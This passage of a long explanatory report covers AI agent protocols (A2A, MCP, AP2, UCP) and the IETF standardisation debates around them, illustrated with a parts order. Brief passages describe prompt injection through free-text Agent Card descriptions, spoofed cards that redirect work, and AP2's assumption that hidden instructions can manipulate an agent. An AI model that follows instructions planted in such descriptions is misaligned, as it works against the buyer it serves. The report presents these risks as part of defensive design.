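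Cisco started AGNTCY, a collection of infrastructure for agents that includes a directory, a common format for describing agents and a messaging system. Its directory can list A2A agents and MCP servers, so AGNTCY partly competes with the other projects and partly supports them. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, a draft for the IETF by Rosenberg and Cisco's Jennings (2025), noted that MCP, A2A and AGNTCY already overlapped in places.

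### Why IBM merged its protocol into A2A

*ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025) explains that IBM and Google had approached the problem in similar ways and wanted a single standard. This is the two companies' own account, since Blair led the work on IBM's protocol and Segal helped lead A2A's. The circumstances support it, though, because the protocols did nearly the same job and had appeared a month apart, and IBM's was less than six months old.

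IBM also had little to lose by switching, because its protocol, unlike X12, had few established users who might object. A2A had launched with more than 50 supporting organisations. IBM had the smaller network and therefore more to gain from compatibility, as Katz and Shapiro's model predicts. IBM got a seat on A2A's technical steering committee, and its team stopped actively developing its own protocol. One adapter made existing BeeAI agents available over A2A, and another let BeeAI applications use outside A2A agents.

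The merger left A2A with fewer direct rivals, but ANP and AGNTCY continued separately. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported.

### The seller's Agent Card

A2A treats agents as opaque, so the buyer's agent sees only what the seller's agent publishes and sends, not its model, tools, memory or plans. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every agent that accepts tasks to provide an Agent Card, a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The card's standard address is `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the company's web domain, but a client can also get the card from a directory or be configured with the card's address in advance.

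Here is a shortened card for the seller of the 500 parts, under A2A version 1.0.

```
{
  "name": "Parts sales agent",
  "description": "Quotes prices and takes orders for machine parts",
  "version": "3.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://seller.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0" },
    { "url": "https://seller.example/a2a-rpc",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "0.3" }
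  ],
  "capabilities": {
    "pushNotifications": true,
    "extensions": [
      { "uri": "https://seller.example/late-delivery/v1", "required": false }
    ]
  },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "token": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "order-parts", "name": "Order parts",
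      "description": "Quotes for and sells parts in the AB series",
      "tags": ["parts", "orders"] }
  ]
}
```

The seller lists its interfaces in order of preference, and the buyer's agent uses the first one it supports. This example uses a token for security, but A2A also allows API keys, certificates for both agents, and two common systems for logging in through another service.

The skill is mostly free text. A2A has no standard name for selling machine parts and doesn't define the fields an order needs. In *A2A v1.0*, part two of a developer guide, Ghumare (2026) notes that developers must therefore use a language model or their own rules to match a task to an agent. A2A also has no standard directory, so the buyer must already know the seller's address or use somebody's catalogue.

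Free text creates a security problem that UDDI's entries didn't have, because the card's descriptions may go straight into the buyer's language model. A dishonest seller could write instructions there, hoping the model will follow them. Ghumare also describes attackers copying a trusted card and changing only the address, so that work goes to them. A card's owner can sign it to prevent this, but A2A doesn't require a signature. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but the buyer still has to decide whether to trust the company behind the key.

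### The order as an A2A task

The buyer's agent starts by sending a message, shown here without some of its fields.

```
{
  "messageId": "7001-1",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Please quote for these parts, delivered by 1 March 2027." },
    { "data": { "part": "AB-500", "quantity": 500,
                "price": 4.00, "currency": "EUR" } }
  ]
}
```

A2A defines `messageId`, `parts`, `text` and `data`, but nothing inside the text or data. The buyer chose the words "quantity" and "price", and A2A doesn't specify whether 500 means pieces or boxes, or whether €4.00 includes tax. A part can also contain a file, so the buyer could send an X12 purchase order and the seller could return a European standard invoice. If both companies had software for those standards, they could rely on the more precise definitions in them.

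The seller's agent can answer with a single message or create a task. A task has an ID and is always in one of eight states:

- Submitted and working mean that the agent has acknowledged the request or is dealing with it.
- Input required and authorisation required mean that the agent has paused because it needs something.
- Completed, failed, cancelled and rejected are final, and the task can't accept further messages.

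The order could run as follows.

| Event | What A2A defines | What A2A leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February: the buyer asks for 500 parts at €4.00 | A message, and a task that moves to "working" | What the buyer wants, including units and tax |
| 2 February: the seller offers €4.20 and 12 March | The task moves to "input required" | That this is an offer, and how long it stands |
| 3 February: the buyer accepts | A reply with the same task ID | Whether the reply binds both companies |
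| 3 February: the seller confirms | An artifact, and the task moves to "completed" | What the confirmation contains |
| 18 March: the parts arrive six days late | Nothing | That the seller owes a deduction of 1% a day |
| 20 March: the seller sends an invoice | Possibly a new task, linked to the first | Whether the amount should be €1,974 or €2,100 |

A2A calls a result, such as a document or a set of data, an artifact. Under the A2A specification, agents should put results in artifacts and use messages for discussion. It's not obvious whether a counter-offer is a result or part of the discussion. The seller in the table sends it as a question, but another seller could treat the quote as a result, complete the task, and wait for the buyer to open a second task to place the order. Both designs follow the specification. A simple program that looks for quotes only in artifacts would miss the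 first seller's quote, just as an X12 program can miss a price by looking in the wrong part of a document. A language model would probably find the quote in either place.

"Completed" is also ambiguous, because the seller could use it once it has confirmed the order or only after delivering the parts. In the table, the task ended on 3 February, so the buyer has to start another task on 18 March to complain about the delay. A2A doesn't specify whether a buyer that cancels a task still owes money. FIPA's version of the contract net had the same gap.

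The discussion may not be preserved either, because the seller's agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history and may keep none from before it created the task. The A2A specification warns against relying on messages to deliver critical information. Companies that expect to argue later about the price or the date should therefore put the agreed terms in an artifact and keep their own copies.

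The transport layer also has a gap, because the seller's agent is allowed, but not required, to use the message ID to recognise an order that arrives twice.

### Pauses and progress reports

The state "authorisation required" lets an agent pause a task when it needs a credential or a person's approval. Suppose the seller's agent must book a delivery slot in the buyer's warehouse system but has no access to it. It pauses the task and explains what it needs. The buyer's agent can refuse, arrange the access itself or ask a manager. If the buyer's agent is itself working on a task for a third agent, it can pause that task too and pass the request up the chain.

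By default, the credential should go directly to the agent that needs it. Two companies can agree to send credentials inside A2A messages, but then every agent along the chain may be able to read them. The A2A specification recommends encrypting these credentials and limiting their use to the agent that asked for them.

For long tasks, the buyer's agent can check the task's status from time to time, keep a connection open for live updates, or give the seller a web address to send notifications to. Every agent must support the first method, while the other two are optional.

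The specification is less clear about when the seller's agent must first reply. One passage requires it to respond to a message immediately. Another requires it to wait until the task finishes or pauses, unless the buyer asks otherwise. Google Cloud's reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, repeats the rule about waiting, so the designers probably intended that one. Still, two teams working only from the specification could build this differently, and a buyer's program that allows only a few seconds for an answer might time out before the seller's agent replies.

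### Bindings, versions and extensions

A2A defines its operations once and specifies three ways to send them, called bindings. One uses JSON-RPC, one uses ordinary web requests, and the third uses gRPC, a faster system that is common inside large companies. An agent that offers more than one binding must provide the same functions through each. But if the buyer's agent supports only gRPC and the seller's supports only JSON-RPC, they can't connect, even though both use A2A. OSI had a similar problem with circuits and datagrams. The problem is easier to fix in A2A because every operation has an equivalent in each binding, so a translator between them should lose very little.

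The buyer's agent includes its A2A version in each request, and the seller's agent returns an error if it doesn't support that version. A request with no version is treated as 0.3, so older clients can keep working with sellers that still support it. Agents can also offer several versions at once. One sample card in Ghumare's guide lists all three bindings at both 1.0 and 0.3, for six interfaces. Supporting both versions makes the change easier for users but gives the agent's owner more software to maintain.

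An A2A extension could add a standard field for the late-delivery deduction. Each extension has a web address as its name, and a new version that is incompatible with the old one needs a new address. If the seller marks an extension as required on its card, the seller's agent must refuse requests from buyers that don't support the extension.

The buyer has no equivalent power. It can ask to use the late-delivery extension, but a seller that doesn't support the extension should ignore that request and continue with the order. The buyer's agent therefore has to check the seller's card first, or it may place an order without the protection it wanted. X.400 and FHIR handle this better because they let the sender mark an addition as one the receiver must not ignore.

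A2A's core is small mainly in that it defines little about business. It is more elaborate than SMTP, with 11 operations, eight task states and three bindings, but it specifies less about a purchase than X12, FIPA or RosettaNet. Like email, it delivers content for the recipient to interpret, but the recipient is now usually a language model. A2A treats agents as opaque, so it doesn't rely on their beliefs as FIPA does, but it doesn't record their commitments either. An outsider can check that a task reached "completed", but can't tell from A2A alone what the seller promised or whether it kept that promise.

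### Does an agent need both protocols?

Officially, MCP and A2A do different jobs. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) puts them in separate layers in its announcement *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*. The buyer's agent would use MCP to check the buyer's stock and A2A to negotiate with the seller's agent, which would use MCP to check the seller's warehouse.

Some developers think MCP is enough, because one agent can present itself to another as a tool. Support for this view includes a 2025 conference talk called "MCP is all you need" and posts by Microsoft and Amazon staff about connecting agents over MCP (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026). Both companies also sit on A2A's steering committee.

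*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, by Predoaia and colleagues, compares two versions of the same system, one built with each protocol. The system turned a plain-language description, for example of a library with books and authors, into a formal software model. One agent coordinated the work, a second wrote the model, a third checked its syntax, and a fourth checked that it matched the description. If either check failed, the coordinator sent the feedback to the second agent for another attempt. The team ran both versions on 30 descriptions, 20 of them fairly complex.

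| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Kinds of protocol feature used to coordinate agents | 4 | 10 |
| Steps each time one agent gives work to another | 2 | 6 |
| Requirements fully met, out of seven | 5 | 6 |

Both versions worked, so MCP can connect agents. The A2A version needed 51% more code, but A2A provided task tracking and a standard way to ask for more information, which MCP developers would have to build themselves. That was the one requirement the team thought MCP failed. Neither protocol fully met the requirement for following a job across several agents.

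The study is weak evidence about how agents from companies that don't know each other would work together. One team wrote all the agents and fixed the order of the work in advance, so nobody had to discover a partner, interpret an unfamiliar skill or settle a dispute. The agents also never asked each other for clarification, and the team judged support for such requests from the specifications. The team also seems a little harsh on MCP, whose June 2025 version let a server ask the user for missing information during a call. The November 2025 version added experimental tasks that a client can check on later.

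These additions make the two layers harder to tell apart. A2A doesn't need MCP underneath it, so they were never layers in the sense that TCP and IP are. There is also no sharp line between a tool and an agent. In an example from Rosenberg and Jennings, a travel agent can book a customer the same seat on a flight either by calling an airline's booking interface or by dealing with the airline's own AI agent.

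MCP even has one advantage for ordering the 500 parts. The seller could offer a tool called `request_quote` whose schema requires a part number, a quantity and a unit, and allows only "piece" or "box" as the unit. That would prevent the mix-up that A2A's free-text skills allow. Each seller would write its own schema, much as each large buyer writes its own EDI guide, but a language model can read a new schema in seconds. A second tool, `accept_quote`, could complete the purchase.

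A2A is more useful when a task is long or its steps are hard to predict, for example if the seller has to ask about a substitute part, wait for the buyer's engineers and then revise the offer. For routine orders, the case for adding A2A to a system that already uses MCP is fairly weak. A seller can offer both, though, because an MCP tool and an A2A agent can use the same ordering software.

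## 2026: Foundations, standards bodies and actual use

A2A released version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and in August it joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs. The announcement, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol, about three times as many as at its launch, and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A support into their cloud platforms.

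The three cloud companies are rivals, so their agreement has some significance. But none of them yet has a large network of trading agents to protect, so none has the reason Katz and Shapiro identified for refusing compatibility. That could change if one of them builds a much larger network than the others.

The shared foundation is weaker evidence. It gives A2A a neutral owner, so Amazon has less reason to worry about Google changing the terms, but it doesn't merge A2A with MCP. The Linux Foundation also hosts other overlapping projects, including AGNTCY and at least two schemes for finding agents.

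### Old agents and new messages

Version 1.0 changed the form of many A2A messages. Suppose the seller's agent has made its counter-offer of €4.20 and pauses the task until the buyer answers. Under version 0.3, it sends an update like this one, slightly shortened:

```
{ "kind": "status-update",
  "taskId": "7001",
  "status": { "state": "input-required" } }
```

Under version 1.0, the same update looks like this:

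```
{ "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "7001",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED" } } }
```

A program built for version 0.3 reads the `kind` field to identify the message type. Version 1.0 dropped that field and uses the name of the outer field instead. A 0.3 program that receives a 1.0 message may therefore stop with an error or skip the message. Skipping is worse, because the buyer never learns of the counter-offer while the seller waits for a reply. A 1.0 program that receives a 0.3 message has the same problem.

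A company with forty agents will seldom update them all on the same day. The version number in each request should prevent many of the resulting failures. But A2A messages also reach programs that never sent a request, such as notification handlers and tools that read logs, which also need updating.

The official toolkits can handle 0.3 messages in a compatibility mode, but they aren't all updated at the same time. Ghumare reports that the JavaScript toolkit reached 1.0 on 22 July, four months after the specification, and that the project now maintains toolkits in six languages. A company that uses several of them could run a mix of versions for months, even if it upgrades promptly. The upgrade does have a benefit, because version 1.0 lets a client ask for a list of its tasks. Under earlier versions, a client that lost its task numbers lost track of the work.

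MCP broke compatibility with its previous version on 28 July. Suppose the buyer's stock-checking server runs on three machines that share the requests. Under the previous version, a client began with a setup request, and the server could reply with a session number that the client had to include in every later request. If the first machine issued the number and the next request went to the second, the second machine might not recognise it, and the request would fail. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that each request now includes the protocol version and the client's details, so any of the three machines can answer it, a design engineers call stateless. Clients built for the old version still open with the setup request, so a server has to support both designs to keep working with them.

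The same release moved some features out of MCP's core into extensions with their own version numbers. One of them is tasks, the feature that had brought MCP closer to A2A, so a buyer can't assume that a seller's MCP server supports long-running tasks.

These changes won't split either protocol as long as users move to the new version. Both projects also chose a good time to make them. If A2A's use really is low, its breaking changes caused little disruption.

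### Five ways to find a seller

Neither protocol gives the buyer's agent a standard way to find a supplier of AB-500 parts, and several groups want to provide one. Most of them build on the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name like `seller.example` into a numerical address.

| Scheme | What the buyer's agent could do with it | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) | Search a registry of agents, tools and other services | Authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face |
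| Agent Name Service (ANS) | Check that an agent belongs to the domain it claims | GoDaddy and others, in the Linux Foundation |
| AIDISCA and AIINDEX | Look up a named agent's address, protocol and abilities in DNS | Verisign |
| DNSid | Find out who answers for an agent, even after its keys or domain change hands | Identity Digital |
| DAWN | Ask a local network or a known organisation which agents it has | The IETF |

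These schemes overlap less than their number suggests. To order from a stranger, the buyer's agent would need to search for a supplier, look up its address and check who owns it, and different schemes could do each job. Some already fit together. When the Linux Foundation took on ANS in November, it announced that a search tool called ANS Finder follows the *ARD Specification* and passes its conformance tests, and that AGNTCY's directory can verify ANS identities. The schemes compete mainly over address lookup, where Verisign's records, DAWN and part of ANS all offer a way to get from a name to an address.

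Commercial interests are also involved. Branscombe (2026) points out in *The protocol proliferation problem* that whoever controls how people find services can influence which services they find, and quotes an analyst who calls the present stage a "land grab". Domain companies will sell more names if every agent needs one. Identity Digital operates more than 34 million domains by its own count, according to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, and GoDaddy and Verisign also make their money from domain names.

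An agent directory could also fill up with dead entries, as IBM and Microsoft's web-service directory did. If agents used the DNS schemes for every connection, those schemes would have the same protection against dead entries as Peppol's lookup service. A search registry has less protection, because the seller may not notice that a stale entry is sending buyers elsewhere.

The IETF was the last to contribute. It held a first session on Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN) in Vienna in July but didn't form a group, although there were already twelve drafts by Hayes's count (*IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*, 2026). It approved the charter in October (IETF, *Discovery of Agents With Names*, 2026).

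The delay was partly due to vague wording. Roman Danyliw, a member of the IETF's steering group, blocked the proposed charter in the August ballot. Danyliw asked how finding agents "between organizations" differed from finding them on the internet, and whether a promise to "consider" security properties meant that the group could ignore them. The approved text fixes both points by requiring less. It replaces "between organizations" with "between cooperating parties with trust relationships". It also requires DAWN to protect discovery information against tampering, but no longer mentions keeping it confidential.

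That last change affects the order of 500 parts. DAWN could give the buyer a list of the agents at a supplier it already deals with. The charter rules out searching the wider internet, choosing an agent by what it can do, managing identities and judging whom to trust, so a buyer looking for a new supplier will need ARD or something like it. But the narrow scope makes DAWN more likely to finish. In an August draft, the IETF planned to have the protocol ready for final review in December 2027. At the average pace Simcoe measured, counting from the charter, it would take until about December 2028.

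### The vote in Vienna

On 23 July 2026, two days after the DAWN session, the IETF considered a second group, agentproto, for communication between agents. An informal session in Montreal in late 2025 had drawn 125 people to the room and about as many online, according to the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes a session planned for March to survey existing efforts and identify what the IETF could usefully do.

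In *Agent Communication Protocols*, the formal request for the July meeting, Krishnan (2026) asked for a protocol for long-lived sessions in which agents and tools could exchange data in both directions. He also asked for a framework showing how to combine this protocol with existing standards for identity, permissions and transport.

The chairs asked the attendees eight questions. The results below come from the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that one of the chairs compiled with an AI agent from the note-takers' notes, the chat and the slides.

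| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
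| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Participants rejected the scope by more than three to one, then voted three to one to form a group whose charter contained that scope. Many evidently wanted a group and expected to rewrite its charter afterwards. That is reasonable, but it means the 154 votes don't show agreement on what the group should do.

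In the last line, more than three people offered to write or review documents for every one who offered to implement the protocols. The comparison is a little unfair, because the chairs added the question about implementation during the session and far fewer people answered it. People who attend standards meetings also don't always decide what their employers build. Still, OSI also had plenty of people willing to write standards, but it lacked working software.

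### A few primitives or a whole framework

The proponents' main example was a business trip. A traveller's agent has passed a hotel booking and a flight booking to other agents, which may have passed them on, and the traveller then says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach the right agents, several steps away and in different companies, and it should overtake any large file already on its way to them. The proponents argued that HTTP, the web's ordinary protocol, can't do this because it treats each request separately, and that WebSocket, which keeps a connection open, can't put one message ahead of another. They proposed a session layer between the transport and protocols like A2A and MCP.

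Critics doubted that this was a job for a protocol. Mark Nottingham asked why a protocol would be better than letting the programs at each end keep track of the conversation. Richard Barnes observed that email, the web and several other successful protocols have no way to pause and resume. Maxwell Gerber pointed out in the chat that MCP was five days away from removing its sessions, which was awkward for the proponents. Jonathan Rosenberg argued instead that MCP's difficulties with sessions showed why a new protocol was needed.

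Brian Trammell argued that agents are "just programs talking to each other", and that the new part is how quickly they form and drop connections. Trammell wanted the IETF to find the smallest set of primitives, or basic building blocks, that these short-lived connections require, and suggested an identifier that agents pass along with the work, plus simple rules for passing it on. In the trip example, the hotel's agent could then match the cancellation to the booking, even though it had never dealt with the traveller's agent.

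Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already has an identifier for messages in the same conversation. Trammell replied that the group could define what such an identifier means, and A2A and other protocols could then use the definition. This standard would be short, perhaps a few pages, and would help only if several protocols adopted it.

Stephen Farrell also wanted a smaller scope, for a different reason. Agents that delegate work must also pass along permission to do it, and Farrell knew of no proof that anyone could handle that information safely. Farrell suggested dropping the framework and waiting until somebody had built a working system.

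Supporters of the framework thought that small pieces would not form a usable system on their own. *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Yao, Liu and Krishnan, 2026), a draft from the week of the meeting, argues that current protocols allow simple tool use and messaging but lack the foundations for open use across the internet. Krishnan told the meeting that the framework would mostly show how to assemble parts that other IETF groups already make. Suhas Nandakumar described the alternative from an implementer's perspective as dozens of agent systems, each with its own transport, that need custom code for every pairing.

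Naveed Ihsanullah gave the best argument for looking beyond primitives. Sessions end and login credentials expire, so an audit trail is of little use unless it identifies someone who was responsible for the agent. Ihsanullah asked whether the group would treat lasting ownership as a building block or assume that another group would handle it. Ihsanullah wrote Identity Digital's DNSid proposal and so has a product to promote, but the gap is real, because a buyer whose parts arrive late will need to know whom to ask for its €126.

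Naming this gap in a framework wouldn't fill it, though. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier IETF framework that arguably nobody had ever deployed, and thought the effort would be worthwhile if it produced even one or two building blocks. The history of TCP/IP gives the most support to Farrell's wish for a working system first, but if companies build those systems separately, they will probably make choices that are hard to reconcile later.

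MCP and A2A already manage conversations and are hosted by the Linux Foundation, so Santosh Pallagatti asked why their developers would rebuild them on a new IETF layer. Agentproto's future may depend on the answer. Ted Hardie suggested presenting the work as a way to carry context between organisations, so that those developers wouldn't see it as a replacement. Somebody from the MCP project had already proposed a change to the charter, which is a promising sign.

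### What happened to agentproto

Some reports were premature. *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026), an article with what looks like an AI byline, reported within days that the IETF had chartered the group "with strong consensus". But the vote in Vienna was not binding, and the chairs still had to confirm the results on a mailing list and reopen the scope.

By autumn, other groups were treating agentproto as established, or soon to be. DAWN's October charter lists it among the working groups DAWN will coordinate with. An IETF agenda for a November session on auditing lists it as related work, alongside four working groups. Neither document gives a date or scope for agentproto, so they are weak evidence that it had its own charter by December, and they don't show how it settled the argument about primitives and frameworks.

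The November agenda suggests that some of that argument moved to a session on whether to form a separate group for audit records, where Rosenberg was due to present one of the use cases. Splitting the work this way keeps each group's task small, but a company that wants its agents to buy parts would have to combine several specifications, which is the problem the framework was meant to solve.

### Are national standards drifting apart?

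The United States has so far left the protocols to industry. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on the security and identity of agents. By contrast, a 1988 purchasing rule required federal agencies to buy OSI products. In its early work on identity, NIST asked how existing login and permission standards could apply to agents, which favours reuse over a new American design.

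Chinese companies are working in the same places as American ones. Five of the nine people who proposed agentproto listed addresses at Alibaba, Huawei or China Mobile. At the Vienna meeting, an Alibaba engineer said the company was deploying MCP, an American protocol. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications have written their own broad set, called Agent Collaboration Protocols, which covers identity, discovery and messaging, and have also taken it to the IETF.

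The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, has an AI Agent Protocol Community Group. The *public-agentprotocol* archive for November 2025 shows regular meetings that autumn, and a member looking for one more supporter to start another group on the meaning of agents' messages. Community groups can publish specifications, but these are not W3C standards. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less duplication between W3C and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) than their many AI projects suggest. For example, one IETF group lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content, while another lets websites check which automated visitor they are dealing with.

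There is little sign yet of separate Chinese and American message formats. A split over identity is more likely, because governments have views on who may issue an identity and which company is liable for an agent. An adapter can't make a German court or a Chinese regulator accept an identity it doesn't recognise.

### Supporters and users

Use of A2A is harder to document than support for it. The August announcement describes A2A as running in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but it doesn't give the number of agents, tasks or companies involved, or name any pair of companies whose agents do business with each other.

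It does say that ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use A2A to connect work across their products. This is useful, but a company that links its Salesforce agent to its SAP agent controls both, so if the agents define "completed" differently, the same IT department can fix them. Use of this kind could explain why A2A's backers report rapid adoption while the developer Dougherty called its use low.

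MCP has better usage figures. When Anthropic donated it to the foundation in December 2025, the company reported 97 million toolkit downloads a month and more than 10,000 active public servers. Downloads overstate use, because automated systems may fetch the same package each time a developer changes a line of code, but it would be hard to reach 97 million without a lot of real use. Most of that use is probably applications calling tools, so it is weak evidence about agents that negotiate.

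A2A's public presence would be fairly easy to measure because Agent Cards have a standard address. A program could request that address from a few million web domains every week, as Kim and Rosu once checked the web-service directory, and then send each agent it found a harmless question. The resulting count would miss agents behind company logins and include many demonstrations. It also wouldn't measure how much people use the agents.

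Google, Amazon and Microsoft run A2A agents for businesses, so they are much better placed to measure actual use. They could publish the number of tasks that pass from one business to another. Even a modest number would be better evidence of use than another hundred names on the list of supporters.

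## 2025 to 2026: Negotiation, records and payment promises

A2A has no standard way to record a promise between agents, so even a count of A2A tasks would not show whether they had made any. Since 2025, several companies have published protocols that partly fill this gap, mostly for payments.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Online payment systems assume a person presses "buy". When an agent presses it, the bank and the seller can't tell whether the person wanted the purchase, and it is unclear who should pay for a mistake. AP2 deals with this through mandates, signed statements of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance,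 the industry group behind passkeys.

### What the buyer signs

AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the seller checks it. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom, and the companies that handle the money check it. Either kind can be closed or open. A closed mandate approves one specific purchase, while an open one sets limits within which the agent can buy while the user is away.

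Suppose the buyer's purchasing manager wants the 500 parts and will pay up to €2,200. The manager signs two open mandates, shortened here:

```
{ "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "seller", "name": "Parts Seller" } ] },
    { "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [ { "id": "line_1", "quantity": 500,
                   "acceptable_items": [ { "id": "AB-500" } ] } ] } ],
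  "cnf": "<the agent's public key>" }

{ "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 220000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "seller", "name": "Parts Seller" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "<hash of the checkout mandate>" } ],
  "cnf": "<the agent's public key>" }
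```

The maximum is in cents. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document, and it changes if the document is altered, so the last constraint ties the payment to this order. Each mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

The manager approves all this on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. AP2 treats every agent as a possible attacker, including the buyer's own, on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from manipulating a language model. A dishonest product description might still trick the agent into a poor choice, but the other companies' checks should stop it from spending €5,000 or paying somebody else.

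The standard constraints in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* cover the seller, the items, the total price, the payment method and the payment date, but not the delivery date. The manager can tell the agent that the parts must arrive by 1 March, but has no standard way to put that in the mandate. Anyone may define a new constraint, but a seller whose software doesn't recognise it must treat the check as failed, and can then ask for the manager's direct approval. This is safer than A2A's rule for unsupported extensions, which lets the order go ahead.

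The quantity also has to match exactly. If the seller has only 480 parts, the agent can't accept them under this mandate, and it can't split the mandate across two orders. The quantity has no unit, so an order for 500 could mean 500 boxes if the seller's catalogue lists AB-500 as a box. The €2,200 limit is a crude but useful check against that misreading, because it would probably stop the order.

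### The order through AP2

| Event | Who signs | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February: the manager sets the limits | The manager, or the agent's provider | The two open mandates |
| 2 February: the seller offers €4.20 and 12 March | Nobody | Nothing |
| 3 February: the seller prepares the checkout | The seller | 500 parts for €2,100, plus any other terms the seller includes |
| 3 February: the agent accepts | The agent | Closed checkout and payment mandates, both with the hash of the seller's checkout |
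| 3 February: the payment goes through | The seller and its payment processor | A checkout receipt with an order number, and a payment receipt |
| 18 March: the parts arrive six days late | Nobody | Nothing |
| The seller owes the buyer €126 | Nobody | Nothing |

Three parties check the mandates between the agent's acceptance and the receipts. The company that holds the buyer's card details checks the payment mandate before it releases a payment token. The seller checks the checkout mandate against its own checkout, and the processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.

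The seller promises to supply the goods when it signs on 3 February. This promise is close to the commitments that researchers once wrote as formulas, and unlike the beliefs in FIPA's standard, it can be checked by an outsider. The seller normally doesn't see the payment mandate, so it doesn't learn that the buyer would have paid €100 more.

### What a dispute could rely on

If the two companies have a dispute, they can produce the checkout mandate, the payment mandate and the two receipts. The hashes link these documents, so neither company can later replace the order with a different one. Together, the documents prove what the seller offered at checkout, what limits the agent had and that the payment was within those limits.

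They don't prove who said what beforehand. AP2 doesn't record the first request for €4.00 and 1 March, the counter-offer or the manager's instructions to the agent. It also leaves the contents of the seller's checkout to other protocols. The sample checkout has one line on shipping and one on returns. A seller could add "deliver by 12 March, less 1% for each day late" and sign it, which would give the buyer good evidence of the promise. AP2 doesn't require sellers to do this.

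AP2 can also weaken the buyer's position. Under the original terms, the seller sent an invoice after delivery, so if the parts were late, the buyer could pay just €1,974. In a normal AP2 checkout, the buyer has already paid €2,100 by then and must ask for €126 back. The agent can set a later payment date, but the amount in a closed payment mandate is fixed.

AP2 lets a bank or similar issuer give the user a credential to sign with, but it also lets the company that provides the agent sign on the user's behalf. In that case the seller is relying on the provider's claim that the user agreed. If the user later denies agreeing, the signature doesn't prove otherwise.

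The specification still has the kind of ambiguities that independent teams run into. Its table gives amount ranges in whole cents, but the example beside it has a maximum of 100.50. Another constraint, the total budget for repeated purchases, appears to use whole dollars. A program that confuses the two units could read a €2,200 limit as €22 or €220,000. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* points out a separate inconsistency in AP2's rules about which signature methods are allowed. These problems are easy to fix in a version 0.2, if somebody does so before many companies build on the specification.

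### Protocols for the checkout itself

AP2 needs another protocol to handle the shopping. Its designers built it to fit the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google, Shopify, Amazon, Walmart, Microsoft, Meta, Stripe and others develop together. Each seller publishes a profile at the standard address `/.well-known/ucp`, listing what it supports, and the buyer's agent sends a link to its own profile with each request. UCP then has the seller compare the two in three steps:

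1. Keep only the capabilities that both profiles list, such as checkout.
2. For each one, choose the newest version that both support, or drop it if there is none.
3. Drop any extension whose parent capability has gone.

This resembles ebXML's plan for comparing company profiles, except that UCP makes the comparison part of every session. An agent doesn't have to register first, though a seller can require it. UCP is explicitly meant for suppliers and purchasing systems as well as shops.

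The comparison can remove a capability the buyer wanted. For example, if the seller doesn't support AP2's mandates, the checkout can continue without signatures. The seller has to list the active capabilities in every response, so a careful agent will notice in time. Once both sides have agreed to use mandates, neither may go back to an unsigned checkout.

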